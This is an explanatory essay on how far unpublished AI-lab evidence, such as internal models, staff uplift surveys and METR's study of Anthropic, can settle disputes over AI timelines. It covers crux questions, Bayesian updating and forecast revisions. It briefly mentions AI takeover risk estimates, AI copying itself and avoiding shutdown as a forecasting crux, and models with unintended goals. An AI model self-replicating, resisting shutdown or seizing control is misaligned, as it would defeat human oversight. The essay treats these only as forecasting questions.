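# What Private AI Lab Data Can and Cannot Settle About AI Timelines

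## What a timeline crux is and what AI labs know that others do not

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a specified level of ability or influence on the world. Forecasters usually assign probabilities to a range of dates and quote the median, the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. Their medians for similar-sounding events differ by years, and sometimes by centuries. The few companies that train the most advanced models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have evidence that outsiders have not seen, including unreleased models, the results of training experiments, and records of how their own researchers use AI. It is unclear how much of the disagreement would remain if everyone could see that evidence, and this depends on what people disagree about.

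A crux is a question whose answer would substantially change a person's forecast. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well language models come up with such questions, requires a good crux to be specific, resolvable, and informative enough to shift beliefs about the larger question. In its example, the larger question is whether the US will enter a recession within two years, and a usable crux is whether investment in AI data centres will plateau or contract in the next six months. Asking whether the economy will "show signs of weakness" would be too vague, since nobody could agree on when it had happened.

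*Five Hinge‑Questions That Decide Whether AGI Is Five Years Away or Twenty*, an online essay about artificial general intelligence (AGI), offers a typical list of timeline cruxes:

- which trend to extrapolate: hardware spending, algorithmic efficiency or revenue
- whether AI that improves its own software can outrun the supply of hardware
- how sharply computing power turns into economic value
- whether automating half of all essential tasks would set off runaway growth
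- how far regulation, safety worries and supply chains will slow everything down

The essay's scoring rule is inconsistent. Three optimistic answers put the median in 2026–2029 and any two pessimistic ones put it past 2040, so a reader who gives three optimistic answers and two pessimistic ones gets both dates. But the essay makes a fair point that the answers will mostly appear in company filings, power-grid data and press releases, so a crux need not depend on secret information.

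### Timeline to what?

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has defined a series of milestones. The earliest in its *AI Futures Model* (2025) is the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates coding. Next comes the superhuman AI researcher (SAR). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines a company as having a SAR roughly when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the best human researchers in the world without any AI. That definition covers only AI research, whereas top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and so could automate white-collar work in general. Superintelligence comes later and would far exceed the best humans at those tasks.

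Large economic effects are a different sort of milestone, because they depend on what firms, customers and regulators do with AI as well as on what AI can do. There is no standard threshold for them, but *Five Hinge‑Questions* suggests one demanding test: three straight years of 6 percent real growth in GDP per head in a G7 country, before general-purpose robots are common.

The forecast date depends on the milestone chosen. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues all thought a SAR would probably arrive during 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, but they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent. The biggest reason for their dates was a study carried out inside Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Nine months earlier, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) had forecast a third milestone,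 the near-complete automation of AI research and development, for around 2032. The two forecasts differ in milestone, method and available evidence, so the five-year gap between them is a poor measure of how much the forecasters disagree.

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a Forecasting Research Institute report by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives a starker example. It describes 22 people, half of them worried about an AI catastrophe and half sceptical, who spent eight weeks of 2023 trying to find out why they disagreed. The two groups gave similar odds that AI would exceed human performance in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains by 2100, with a median of 88 percent among the worried and 90 percent among the sceptics. But they differed widely on when AI would displace humans as the primary force determining the future. The worried group's median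 was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

People also disagree about how quickly one milestone leads to the next. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025 with researchers, forecasters and policy experts. Some participants found it self-evident that AI good enough to do AI research would succeed at many other things. Others expected each new field to require its own costly data gathering, or rounds of real-world trial and error that thinking cannot replace. If the second group is right, a lab could fully automate its own research years before AI has large effects elsewhere. An economist may therefore learn little from a lab finding that suggests the SAR will arrive sooner.

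### What a lab can see

Private lab data are what an AI company knows but has not published. Some kinds help predict much further ahead than others. The table gives rough spans, based on when in a model's life each kind of data appears.

| Private data | What they show | How far ahead they look |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models | What the next public models will be able to do | Weeks to months, until release |
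| Small-scale training experiments | Whether a new method or dataset gets more from the same computing power | To the next large training run, perhaps the one after |
| Loss curves of large runs | Whether a model in training is learning as well as its makers predicted | To the end of that run |
| Staff use of AI | How much research work AI does today, and how much checking it needs | Not at all; use trails ability |
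| Compute allocation and hiring | What managers expect AI to contribute | Some months |
| Contracts and plans | How many chips and how much power and money a company has lined up, and what it is aiming for | Up to several years, subject to change |

Toner and colleagues heard at the workshop that researchers at the leading companies often start working with new models before the public can. Each company decides how long that head start lasts. If AI becomes important to a lab's own research, the lab has a reason to keep its best model to itself for longer, which would widen the gap between what insiders and outsiders know.

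Training experiments give a lab information about models it has not yet built. Before a lab commits months of computing to a large run, it tries out changes on small ones and compares their pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The comparison gives a compute multiplier, which is how many times more compute the old training recipe needs than the new one to reach the same loss. If the old recipe needs 2,000 chip-hours and the new one needs 1,000 (invented numbers), the multiplier is 2, and a large run with the new recipe has twice the effective compute of the same run with the old one. Toner and colleagues rate such measurements as especially valuable and fairly easy to collect. But a trick that helps a small model may help a large one less, and a given drop in loss does not produce a fixed gain on practical tasks.

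Records of staff use, by contrast, cover real work, but only work that has already happened. One employee at the workshop described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built by himself. Such reports are vivid but hard to combine, and more systematic evidence can rest on little data. When Anthropic judged in February 2026 that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do an entry-level researcher's job, it relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. The model had already topped out on most of the company's tests of autonomous work.

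Budgets show what managers believe. Toner and colleagues propose tracking the share of computing power that goes to experiments that AI mainly designs, which would indicate how far a company's leaders trust AI to choose research directions. Hiring is a slower signal, and in a fast transition AI could sideline human researchers before a company changed its recruitment plans. Contracts for chips and electricity cover the longest period, but they determine a company's supplies, not what it will achieve with them. Some plans are public, such as OpenAI's announced goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, which is evidence of ambition and perhaps of confidence.

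### Two yardsticks

Much of this evidence comes in one of two units. The first is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale from the research group Epoch AI that merges many benchmarks, as standard sets of test tasks are known. A single benchmark stops being informative once the best models all score near the top, and different models have often taken different tests. Epoch AI borrows its solution from educational testing, where item response theory lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, places models and benchmarks on one scale. In simplified form:

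expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* = σ(α<sub>b</sub> × (C<sub>m</sub> − D<sub>b</sub>))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. A computer fits every C, D and α at once to the whole table of known results, and C is the model's index score.

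The index's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Epoch AI set them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Only differences between models' scores and changes in the slope of the trend are meaningful. A steeper slope means faster progress, so forecasters watch the index for signs that AI has begun to speed up AI research.

Anthropic keeps its own version of the public index, called the AECI. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the document of test results that accompanies the model; Anthropic, 2026) distinguishes the two. The AECI adds hundreds of benchmarks, most of them unpublished, and *Epoch AI*, a reference page, notes that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. Outsiders have only a partial view of the AECI results. Anthropic published them as a plot, so *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, by a statistical consultant, relies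 on values read off that plot.

One unreleased model shows both the use of such a scale and its limits. Anthropic's best models up to Claude Opus 4.6 gained about 13.6 AECI points a year, according to a company estimate quoted in a comment on the forum post *Over eight months of progress in two*. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal-only "Model 2", 1.5 points ahead of its Mythos 5. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* converts that lead to about a month of progress. But Mowshowitz suspects the figure is too low, because Model 2 made a big jump on a test of whether it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, and the company may not have given it a full set of general skills. A single score averages over such differences between skills. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) documents a milder case among public models.

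The second unit is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, has the model attempt the same tasks, fits a curve of the model's success rate against the human times, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. The hours measure difficulty, so a model with a ten-hour horizon may finish a ten-hour task in minutes. Epoch AI noted that when the ECI first appeared, a gain of 5 points roughly matched one doubling of the time horizon.

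Time horizons have grown steadily enough that forecasters are tempted to extrapolate the trend, but a small uncertainty about its shape can change the forecast greatly. The AI Futures Project's model includes a parameter for whether successive doublings get easier or harder. A February 2026 METR research note found that plausible values of this parameter move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The note also suggests that the time horizon may be too poorly defined to determine the parameter. The two measures may also share errors. Both appeared to show AI progress speeding up in 2024, but *General capability and capabilities generally*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that the same measurement quirk might explain both results, in which case neither confirms the other.

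### When a finding can change a forecast

Evidence can resolve a crux only if people on the two sides assign it different probabilities under their rival hypotheses. Bayes' rule makes this exact. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

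Suppose Forecaster A gives an 80 percent chance that a milestone will arrive within two years, and Forecaster B gives 20 percent. A lab then shows them both a striking result from an unreleased model. They agree that a lab would get such a result with probability 0.8 if the milestone is near and 0.3 if it is not, so the likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.3, or about 2.7. A's odds rise from 4 to about 10.7, or 91 percent, and B's rise from 0.25 to about 0.67, or 40 percent.

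Both have moved, B by a great deal, but they are still 51 percentage points apart, down from 60. A's odds are still sixteen times B's, as they were before the finding. If the lab had run the same test without getting the result, A would have dropped to 53 percent and B to 7. B would need four independent findings of this strength to pass 90 percent, and findings that concern the same model or come from overlapping benchmarks are rarely independent.

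Forecaster C also starts at 20 percent but thinks the result has probability 0.8 whether or not the milestone is near, perhaps because C expects AI to master the task early. The ratio is 1, so C stays at 20 percent. C has read the data correctly but disagrees with B about what the result means, and a second result of the same kind will not help. Toner and colleagues met this difficulty at their workshop, where people who expected rapid progress and people who expected a plateau could each fit contrary data into their existing views.

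Toner and colleagues point out that companies may share information selectively, for example to attract investment. If a lab would have found something impressive to publish whether or not the claim in question were true, its announcement has a likelihood ratio close to 1, even if the complete records would have a much larger one. This is a reason to value access that lets outsiders choose what to look at.

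### Scoring questions by the value of their answers

A likelihood ratio measures the force of an answer once it has arrived. It leaves out how likely that answer was in the first place. A leaked document proving that a lab already had a SAR would settle a great many arguments, but a forecaster who thinks such a document has one chance in ten thousand of existing should not plan research around it. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore scores questions by their value of information (VOI), which is how much uncertainty about the main question a forecaster expects the answer to remove. Dai and colleagues, some of whom work at the institute, write it as

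VOI = H(p) − q × H(p₁) − (1 − q) × H(p₀)

where p is the current probability of the main event, q is the probability that the crux resolves "yes", and p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities the forecaster would hold after a "yes" and after a "no". H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest at 50 percent and falls to zero at 0 and 100. Someone who is already nearly certain has little left to learn, so McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, also report VOI as a percentage of the most that any question could be worth to that person, the value of simply learning the outcome.

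In the invented example, the lab result scores about 18 percent for A, 17 percent for B and zero for C. Real questions score far lower. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 24 experts and skilled forecasters, turned their answers into 75 questions about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and had eight forecasters with strong track records rate them. The best question, on whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffective, averaged 6.3 percent of the maximum score. For comparison, they also took popular questions from forecasting platforms, the best of which reached 0.28 percent. Extinction by 2100 is a more distant target than a SAR, so questions about nearer milestones may well score higher.

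A companion measure, the value of discrimination, estimates how much an answer would narrow the gap between two people. Rosenberg and colleagues applied it to their worried and sceptical participants. One of the strongest cruxes resolving by 2030 was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For the median pair of participants, the answer was expected to shrink a gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of roughly 5 percent. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that the reduction is small partly because two people who could be brought together by one question would probably disagree less already.

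All the participants' scores depend on people's predictions about their own future opinions. McCaslin and colleagues propose to test these predictions as the first questions resolve in 2030, by checking whether the forecasters change their minds as much as they expected to.

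## The view that inside data are the best evidence for short timelines

The case for inside data starts from the claim that AI research will be automated before most other work. A company that automates AI research could set its AI researchers to build better AI, which would then learn to do most other work. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the step from a SAR to a TED-AI or superintelligence as quick. If so, the best early sign of every later milestone is how far a company has automated its own research. Public models, revenue and adoption by ordinary firms all lag behind this automation, which only the companies can observe directly.

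Outsiders who see only public models may miss a change of pace. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves AI), Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that Anthropic's public models fit a pattern of steady progress with one jump, at Claude Mythos. The company's internal models do not fit that pattern, and with the latest of them included, Mowshowitz estimates that progress is at about 1.9 times its earlier rate. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, adds that AI companies get better results from the same model because they can run it with vastly more computing power than customers can.

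A modest-looking figure for overall progress can also hide a large change in how researchers work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives the argument. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic. Suppose a company's overall progress doubles and none of the gain comes from extra training compute. Better algorithms were only one source of the earlier progress, so they must now arrive more than twice as fast. If they had supplied half of it, they must arrive three times as fast; if two-thirds, 2.5 times. Cotra allows for 2 to 3 times. But researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally:

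rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(research labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute follows its old trend, effective labour must rise by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises this to about 10 times because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, and notes that Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about 12 times. The estimate depends heavily on the weights given to labour and compute. If labour counted for two-thirds and compute for one-third, the range of 4 to 9 would fall to roughly 3 to 5. That would still be a large change in how a company works, and little of it would show in its products until later.

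### From staff speed-ups to a date

The AI Futures Project has published an explicit method for turning such data into dates. Its model originally used METR's time horizons to estimate when the Automated Coder would arrive. In an August post, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) call that approach serviceable but very weak, because nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite one would be enough. They prefer coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at AI companies.

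An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help. The method therefore tracks uplift minus 1, the part that AI adds, and assumes that this quantity doubles at regular intervals. Daniel Kokotajlo's median inputs were:

- a present uplift of 2
- a doubling time of five months
- an uplift of 20 when the Automated Coder arrives

Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings (log₂ 19). At five months each, that is about 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026, the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028.

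The inputs are much less certain than the arithmetic. Kokotajlo's figure of 2 for present uplift is a compromise. A METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, which is probably too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. An internal Anthropic survey from April 2026 averaged 4. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, privately estimated 1.7 for AI research labour as a whole. Starting from 4 instead of 2 would bring the date forward to September 2027, and starting from 1.04 would push it back to about the spring of 2030. By comparison, raising the finishing line from 20 to 32, the median in the project's full model, adds less than four months. Because present uplift concerns what is happening inside companies today, better inside data could narrow the forecast a great deal.

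The doubling time is estimated from two surveys of Anthropic staff. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus 1 rose from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Eli Lifland and colleagues lengthen this to about three and a half months because the model behind the second figure was above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo used five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower.

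Staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them. Lifland and colleagues answer that this would distort the doubling time only if the bias had grown. That is right if the exaggeration is proportional and constant, since staff who always report twice the true gain would still give the correct doubling time. But the two figures are hard to compare. The first is a median among people picked from the 30 heaviest users of the coding tool Claude Code, and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey. In May, METR (2026) had judged that the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, citing the survey's small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions.

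As a check, the AI Futures Project also ran its model on time horizons and on company revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. With Kokotajlo's inputs, all three methods gave similar dates. This gave Kokotajlo some confidence, though the project admits in the post that it may have unconsciously favoured inputs that confirmed its existing views. All three methods could run on published company figures or outside estimates. In August, the project had very little of the inside data that its method needed.

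### How the forecasts moved in 2026

The AI Futures Project's earlier record is the best argument for wanting more inside data. Its December 2025 model put full coding automation three to five years later than its previous model had. The project said a significant reason was that it had become less bullish about how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario with events and found measurable progress running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. The speed-up of AI research was one of the things behind schedule, mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of how large it had been in early 2025. They had written the scenario before seeing a METR study in which AI slowed developers down. In a discussion of the grading, the AI Futures Project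 wrote, "We really wish we had better estimates of uplift."

Forecasts then moved earlier, at first on public evidence. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, because time horizons had grown faster than they expected and coding agents had become much more useful. By August the medians were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. All three used the same model, but their medians spanned more than two years because they chose different inputs and adjusted the output differently. Lifland, for instance, moved the date later to allow for unknown flaws in the model and for shortages of training data.

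In November METR reported that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as before, with perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland and colleagues read this as an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times (2 to the power 0.8 is about 1.74). On that measure, reality was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the probability of a speed-up that large by November had been below 4 percent.

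They then estimated in several ways when a SAR, a later milestone than the Automated Coder, would arrive. In the table, "research taste" means skill at choosing which experiments to run.

| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent pace of progress in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
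| Extend the growth in research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Run the full model, keeping only cases with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Every row depends on evidence from Anthropic, whether through METR's estimate, the company's own figures or its employees' reports. Agreement between the rows is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement between five independent measurements would be. The last row also changes with more data. When Lifland and colleagues kept only cases that also had a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the model's dates moved later because those cases implied slower growth.

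They finally judged that a SAR would probably arrive during 2027 and put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent, which was less extreme than the February date. They had published in a hurry and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions. They also had no firm view on why their August model had been so wrong. It may have been less wrong than it looked, since METR would not have been surprised if the true overall acceleration were as low as 1.3, which would leave much less to explain.

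The public cannot check which is right. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Even people who saw that evidence could interpret much of it in several plausible ways. Forecasters who changed their predicted dates in November therefore relied largely on METR's judgement of the data rather than the data themselves.

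### Who else changed their forecasts

Mowshowitz counts Paul Christiano and Dwarkesh Patel among the prominent people who revised their views after METR's study. Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, once led alignment work at OpenAI and recently joined OpenAI's board. Speaking as a private citizen in an interview summarised in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave a 1 in 3 chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports his lower figure for an actual takeover and his call for AI companies to stop work on better algorithms immediately.

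Christiano's reasoning bears on the first premise of the inside-data view, that automated AI research leads to everything else. He argues that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still acquire abilities that left humans little chance of competing with it or controlling it. If so, a company need not wait for years of experience in the outside world, and its internal research record is a good guide to what comes next. He also sits on OpenAI's board, which makes his forecast harder to interpret. The forecast may draw on private knowledge, which would make it more valuable, but listeners can't tell how much it does.

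Patel, who hosts the podcast on which Christiano appeared, had been more sceptical, arguing for a year and a half that AI models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their usefulness at work. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) maintains that criticism and rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 could already automate all white-collar work. Patel nevertheless expects recursive self-improvement to produce superintelligence by 2030. A person can therefore accept the common complaints about today's models and still treat progress in automating AI research as the evidence that matters.

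In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought also describes a strong update towards shorter timelines if METR's findings hold. In *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström says that Christiano's interview added to a shift already under way. Several of these reactions go back to one study of one company, and Häggström was partly responding to Christiano, so they are not separate pieces of evidence about AI. A reader who has already taken METR's study into account would be double-counting it by updating again each time another expert cites it.

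The AI researcher Ege Erdil still had longer timelines. In a debate with Kokotajlo three weeks after the study (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*), Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50 percent. Erdil's median for full automation was 2040.

### Whether insiders had already told the public

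Mowshowitz thinks that most of these people updated too late. Those with inside information were already "shouting from the rooftops" that timelines were short, so Mowshowitz asks what anyone had expected METR to find. Someone who had taken the warnings seriously would have predicted something like METR's result and made only minor updates when it came out, as Mowshowitz did.

The public record included numbers as well as warnings. According to Mowshowitz, the Claude Opus 5.5 system card published six weeks earlier estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, while Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Cotra notes that in the week of METR's report, Anthropic's S-1 (the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public) said the company "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress.

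There are good reasons to discount what insiders say. People who expect powerful AI soon are more likely to join an AI company, so many of its staff would hold that view whether or not it was right. Companies also have a reason to predict powerful AI soon because they want to attract investors and recruits, and Anthropic was about to sell shares. Outsiders had discounted insiders' claims before. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at around 6 percent, despite Anthropic's prediction.

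A discounted claim is still some evidence. Kokotajlo and colleagues made this point in April, when some company researchers they respected kept saying, in public and in private, that automated AI research would come sooner than the project expected. If nobody at the companies had thought an Automated Coder possible by 2029, that would have been a strong reason to doubt it, so the fact that some people did think so must be some evidence in favour. It is weak evidence, because with thousands of employees a few would probably hold that view anyway, and Kokotajlo and colleagues gave it little weight.

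The discount also suits forecasts better than reports of what is happening now. An employee's date for superintelligence depends on the same disputed assumptions as anyone else's, whereas an outsider with access can check the present pace of research. When METR did so, it found little sign of exaggeration. Anthropic's public risk report in August had described the speed-up from AI as significant but short of a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2, thought this more likely too high than too low, and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's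 early-warning threshold. Here the public wording leaned towards understatement, which a motive to hype does not explain. But this is one statement by one company, and a company may also have reasons to play down how close it is to a threshold in its own safety policy.

Mowshowitz's argument is weaker on the size of the speed-up. Insiders who saw a speed-up of 1.3 might have given much the same general warning as insiders who saw one of 2, but the two figures lead to very different dates in the AI Futures Project's model. A company's own estimate is open to the objection about interests. METR's study was more informative because its staff chose what to examine and, by Mowshowitz's account, had not expected to find substantial acceleration. Mowshowitz would also have preferred fewer redactions and wants Congress to obtain the full report, which would be of little use if insiders' statements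 had already conveyed its contents.

Listening to insiders earlier also did not lead Mowshowitz to the AI Futures Project's dates. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in that year as the baseline.

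## The view that insiders are only months ahead

Inside information is worth less to a forecaster if the public will soon have it too. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026), Buck Shlegeris, a colleague of Greenblatt's at Redwood Research, guesses that working at a leading AI company would tell him about as much as being able to see 2.5 months into the future.

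### The crystal-ball comparison

Shlegeris imagines choosing between a crystal ball that shows him everything he would otherwise know *n* months from now, including rumours as well as published research, and joining a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic to learn what its staff know. He looks for the *n* at which he would have no preference. His answer is close to the median view of the company employees he has asked, but he is not very sure of it and would like someone to run a proper survey.

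The figure applies to people as well informed as he is. He talks to researchers at the leading companies all the time, hears industry rumours and occasionally receives what look like leaks of important secrets. A forecaster who relies on published sources would learn more from the same job, so *n* would be larger for most people.

Shlegeris also asks what information would help him make AI go well, which is a broader aim than predicting dates. He most wants to know about safety work: how companies train a model's character, how they combine safety training with training for ability, and how their staff react to signs that a model has goals its makers did not intend. He ranks knowledge of what new models can do second and knowledge of algorithms last. Someone interested only in timelines would probably choose a smaller *n*, because companies usually reveal a model's abilities within months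 but may never reveal how they trained its character.

Even an employee would not see everything, because companies keep some information from most of their staff. Shlegeris thinks a technical job would close more than half of the gap in knowledge between an outsider like him and the chief executive. Full access to a company's records should therefore be worth more than 2.5 months.

### Long-kept secrets and surprised insiders

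AI companies have sometimes kept important models secret for much longer than that. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it in March 2023, and outsiders would have liked to know how much more intelligent it was than they expected. OpenAI also kept o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, secret for about ten months. Shlegeris counts from November 2023, when the project already existed under the name Q*, to the model's release in September 2024.

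Some secrets were about methods. People at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling laws before DeepMind published them. These laws describe how best to divide a training budget between a larger model and more data. Knowing them would have helped outsiders predict progress. OpenAI staff also learned early that more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on multi-step tasks would not by itself bring massive gains. That was a reason to expect slower progress, so inside information does not always shorten timelines.

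The estimate of 2.5 months can be consistent with secrets that lasted seven or ten months, because each of those secrets was a single discovery, usually at one company. The crystal ball would show news from every company, whereas an employee learns a few things very early and much less about competitors. Shlegeris also suspects that companies now have fewer secrets of this importance.

Insiders have been surprised as well. ChatGPT's success in late 2022 seems to have astonished even the people who built it. By the dates above, OpenAI had already finished pretraining GPT-4, so its staff misjudged the public's reaction even though they had a much better model. Later, V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was much better than most people expected, including employees of American AI companies. A company's own training records contain little information about how customers will react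 or what competitors will build.

Seeing only one company's data can also distort conclusions about AI research in general. In November 2026 OpenAI published data showing that its researchers had increased their use of AI coding tools about tenfold since July, but that the number of experiments per researcher had almost stopped growing. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, counts this as evidence against METR's finding at Anthropic. If AI were nearly doubling the pace of research at Anthropic, Grendel1209 argues, a company with models almost as good should show a large gain too. This comparison requires data from both companies, and even then it is suggestive at best, because researchers could be running better or larger experiments without running more of them.

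### How far internal models are ahead

In August 2025 the usual delay was still months. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) said that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spent months in internal use before release. At the time, OpenAI was holding back a model that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Shlegeris thinks competition has since shortened the delay. Companies now tend to release a model soon after they finish training and testing it. Although Anthropic had no plans to release Mythos, it published the model's test results one month after starting to use it internally.

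METR's chart of Anthropic's models gives a more recent measurement. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, notes that two of the unreleased models on the chart score 1.6 to 1.7 AECI points higher than public models with the same dates. That lead is about three weeks of progress at the recent pace of 29 points a year, or about six weeks at Anthropic's earlier pace of 13.6 points a year.

Insiders probably know more than a three-week lead suggests. dprkay thinks each pair is two versions of the same pretrained model. If so, the comparison leaves out any models the company was still training at the time. The comparison also leaves out research methods and may understate a lead in research ability, as Mowshowitz suspected it did for Model 2.

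### What open models reveal about secrets

Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can download, run and study the models. If these open-weight models quickly match the best closed models, whose weights are kept private, the open-weight developers must have learned the closed developers' methods, found others that work as well, or made up the difference in some other way. The time open-weight models take to catch up is therefore a rough guide to how long an advantage in methods lasts.

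Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points, since January 2026. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 in April 2026, five months after Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5. Shlegeris concludes that the leading companies have little "secret sauce", especially since open developers have less computing power and worse data. Outsiders can also learn much of how modern training works from open models, although the developers keep some details secret, such as the mix of training data.

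Distillation weakens this inference. A developer distils a stronger model by training its own model on the stronger model's outputs. This can pass on an ability without revealing how the original developer produced it. Shlegeris acknowledges in a footnote that open developers probably distilled a good deal, so their algorithms are further behind than their scores suggest.

Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K2.5, came out almost six months after GPT-5 and scored within 2 points of it, with roughly an eleventh of the estimated training compute. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train, and speculatively puts GPT-5 at 6.6 × 10²⁵. Better algorithms, distillation or both could explain the lower compute, but the scores don't show which. A four-month gap in ability could therefore correspond to a shorter or longer gap in knowledge.

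At least one recent secret has lasted longer than that. Anthropic attributed the jump in ability at Mythos to human research but withheld the details from the public as "research-sensitive", according to a passage quoted in *Over eight months of progress in two*. Outside reviewers received more information. Everyone else knows that the advance happened and roughly how large it was, which is enough to update a trend line. But a forecast of the next two years depends on whether it was a single lucky discovery or the first of several, and they can't judge that.

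### Testing the estimate in November 2026

When METR reported its findings at Anthropic, some forecasts moved by a year or more. In August, Kokotajlo had put even odds on a SAR before 2029, and by 10 November Lifland and colleagues all expected one in 2027. A shift that large is consistent with the information being worth only 2.5 months, because that figure measures how far ahead the information lets a forecaster see, not how much it changes the forecast. A crystal ball that showed only tomorrow's news could move a forecast by ten years if the news were surprising enough.

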